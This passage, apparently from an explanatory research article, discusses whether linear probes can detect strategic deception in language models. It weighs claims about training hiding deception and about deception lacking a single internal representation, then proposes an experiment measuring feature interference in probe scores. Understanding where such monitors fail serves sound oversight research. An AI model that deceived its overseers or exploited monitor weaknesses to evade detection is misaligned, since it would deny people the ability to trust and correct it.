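The team also thinks that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to hide deception from probes than from text monitors, because models rely on their internal representations to perform well and training puts less pressure on those representations than on the output. The team concedes that probes may pick out the wrong representation and that generalisation may be harder for them than for monitors based on language models. Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models, detection of prompted lies improved with the lying model's capability, which provides some support for optimism.

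Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a probe works on strategic deception, because the labelled examples do not exist. They do not claim that probes will fail, but they question whether all lies share an internal cause. A chess program may often play a particular kind of attack without having an internal feature that represents it, because it chooses each move through a general search. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single representation behind it.

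How much interference matters depends on how models represent strategic deception, which is disputed. If the representation is strong, interference matters less, because doubling a feature's strength divides K by four. If there is no common representation, even perfectly separated features would not provide a general deception monitor. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, but may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

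### An experiment to isolate interference

To isolate interference, an experiment has to keep the label fixed and change only the unrelated content. The following design builds on comparisons by von Klinski and colleagues but does not come from a published source.

1. Choose simple questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral context. Prepare a true and a false answer to each, and place both after the same instructions. Across the questions, the false answer should be the expected one as often as the true answer is, so that obedience does not predict the label.
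2. Before each question, insert a passage of fixed length on unrelated subjects, such as cooking, chess or geology. Vary the number of subjects, and draw many random passages for each number.
3. Check that the model still knows the true answer, since a passage could change its beliefs. Also check that the passage changes the activations at the answer tokens. Otherwise the unrelated features are not active where the probe reads.
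4. Record the probe's average score over the answer, and calculate its mean and variance across passages separately for each question and label.
5. Repeat the test with passages on related subjects, such as fraud trials, spy fiction or corporate scandals.

Random interference should increase the variance of the score by about the same amount for true and false answers, without changing the mean. Related features should shift the mean, particularly in the fifth step. If the probe mainly detects obedience, its errors should depend on which answer the instructions call for, regardless of the passage's topic.

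One can calculate the expected size of random interference without counting features. The activation's total variance across the passages is the sum of the variances of its d coordinates. The variance along a random unit vector is, on average, 1/d of this total. If the variance along the probe, scaled to length 1, is about the same, its interference is no worse than random. A much larger variance would mean that the probe overlaps strongly with features that vary between passages.

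The effect of feature interference may be small. Suppose a monitor in 8,192 dimensions has a separation of 4 and a false alarm rate of 1%. Adding 100 unrelated features of unit strength would increase the variance of its readings by 20% and raise the false alarm rate to about 1.7%. Detecting the increase in variance at three standard errors would take about 1,100 independent readings for each condition.

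Researchers could also add feature directions from a sparse autoencoder directly to the activation. This controls the number of features exactly, but for a linear probe it only measures how much each feature direction overlaps with the probe direction, which can be calculated with a dot product. Researchers need real passages to learn which features occur together.

The last step is to train new linear probes on increasingly large sets of answers that follow many different passages, then test them on new passages. Errors that disappear with more training data came from a poor choice of vector. If the error rate levels off while the variance due to unrelated passages remains large enough to explain it, interference is limiting how low the error rate of linear probes can go.
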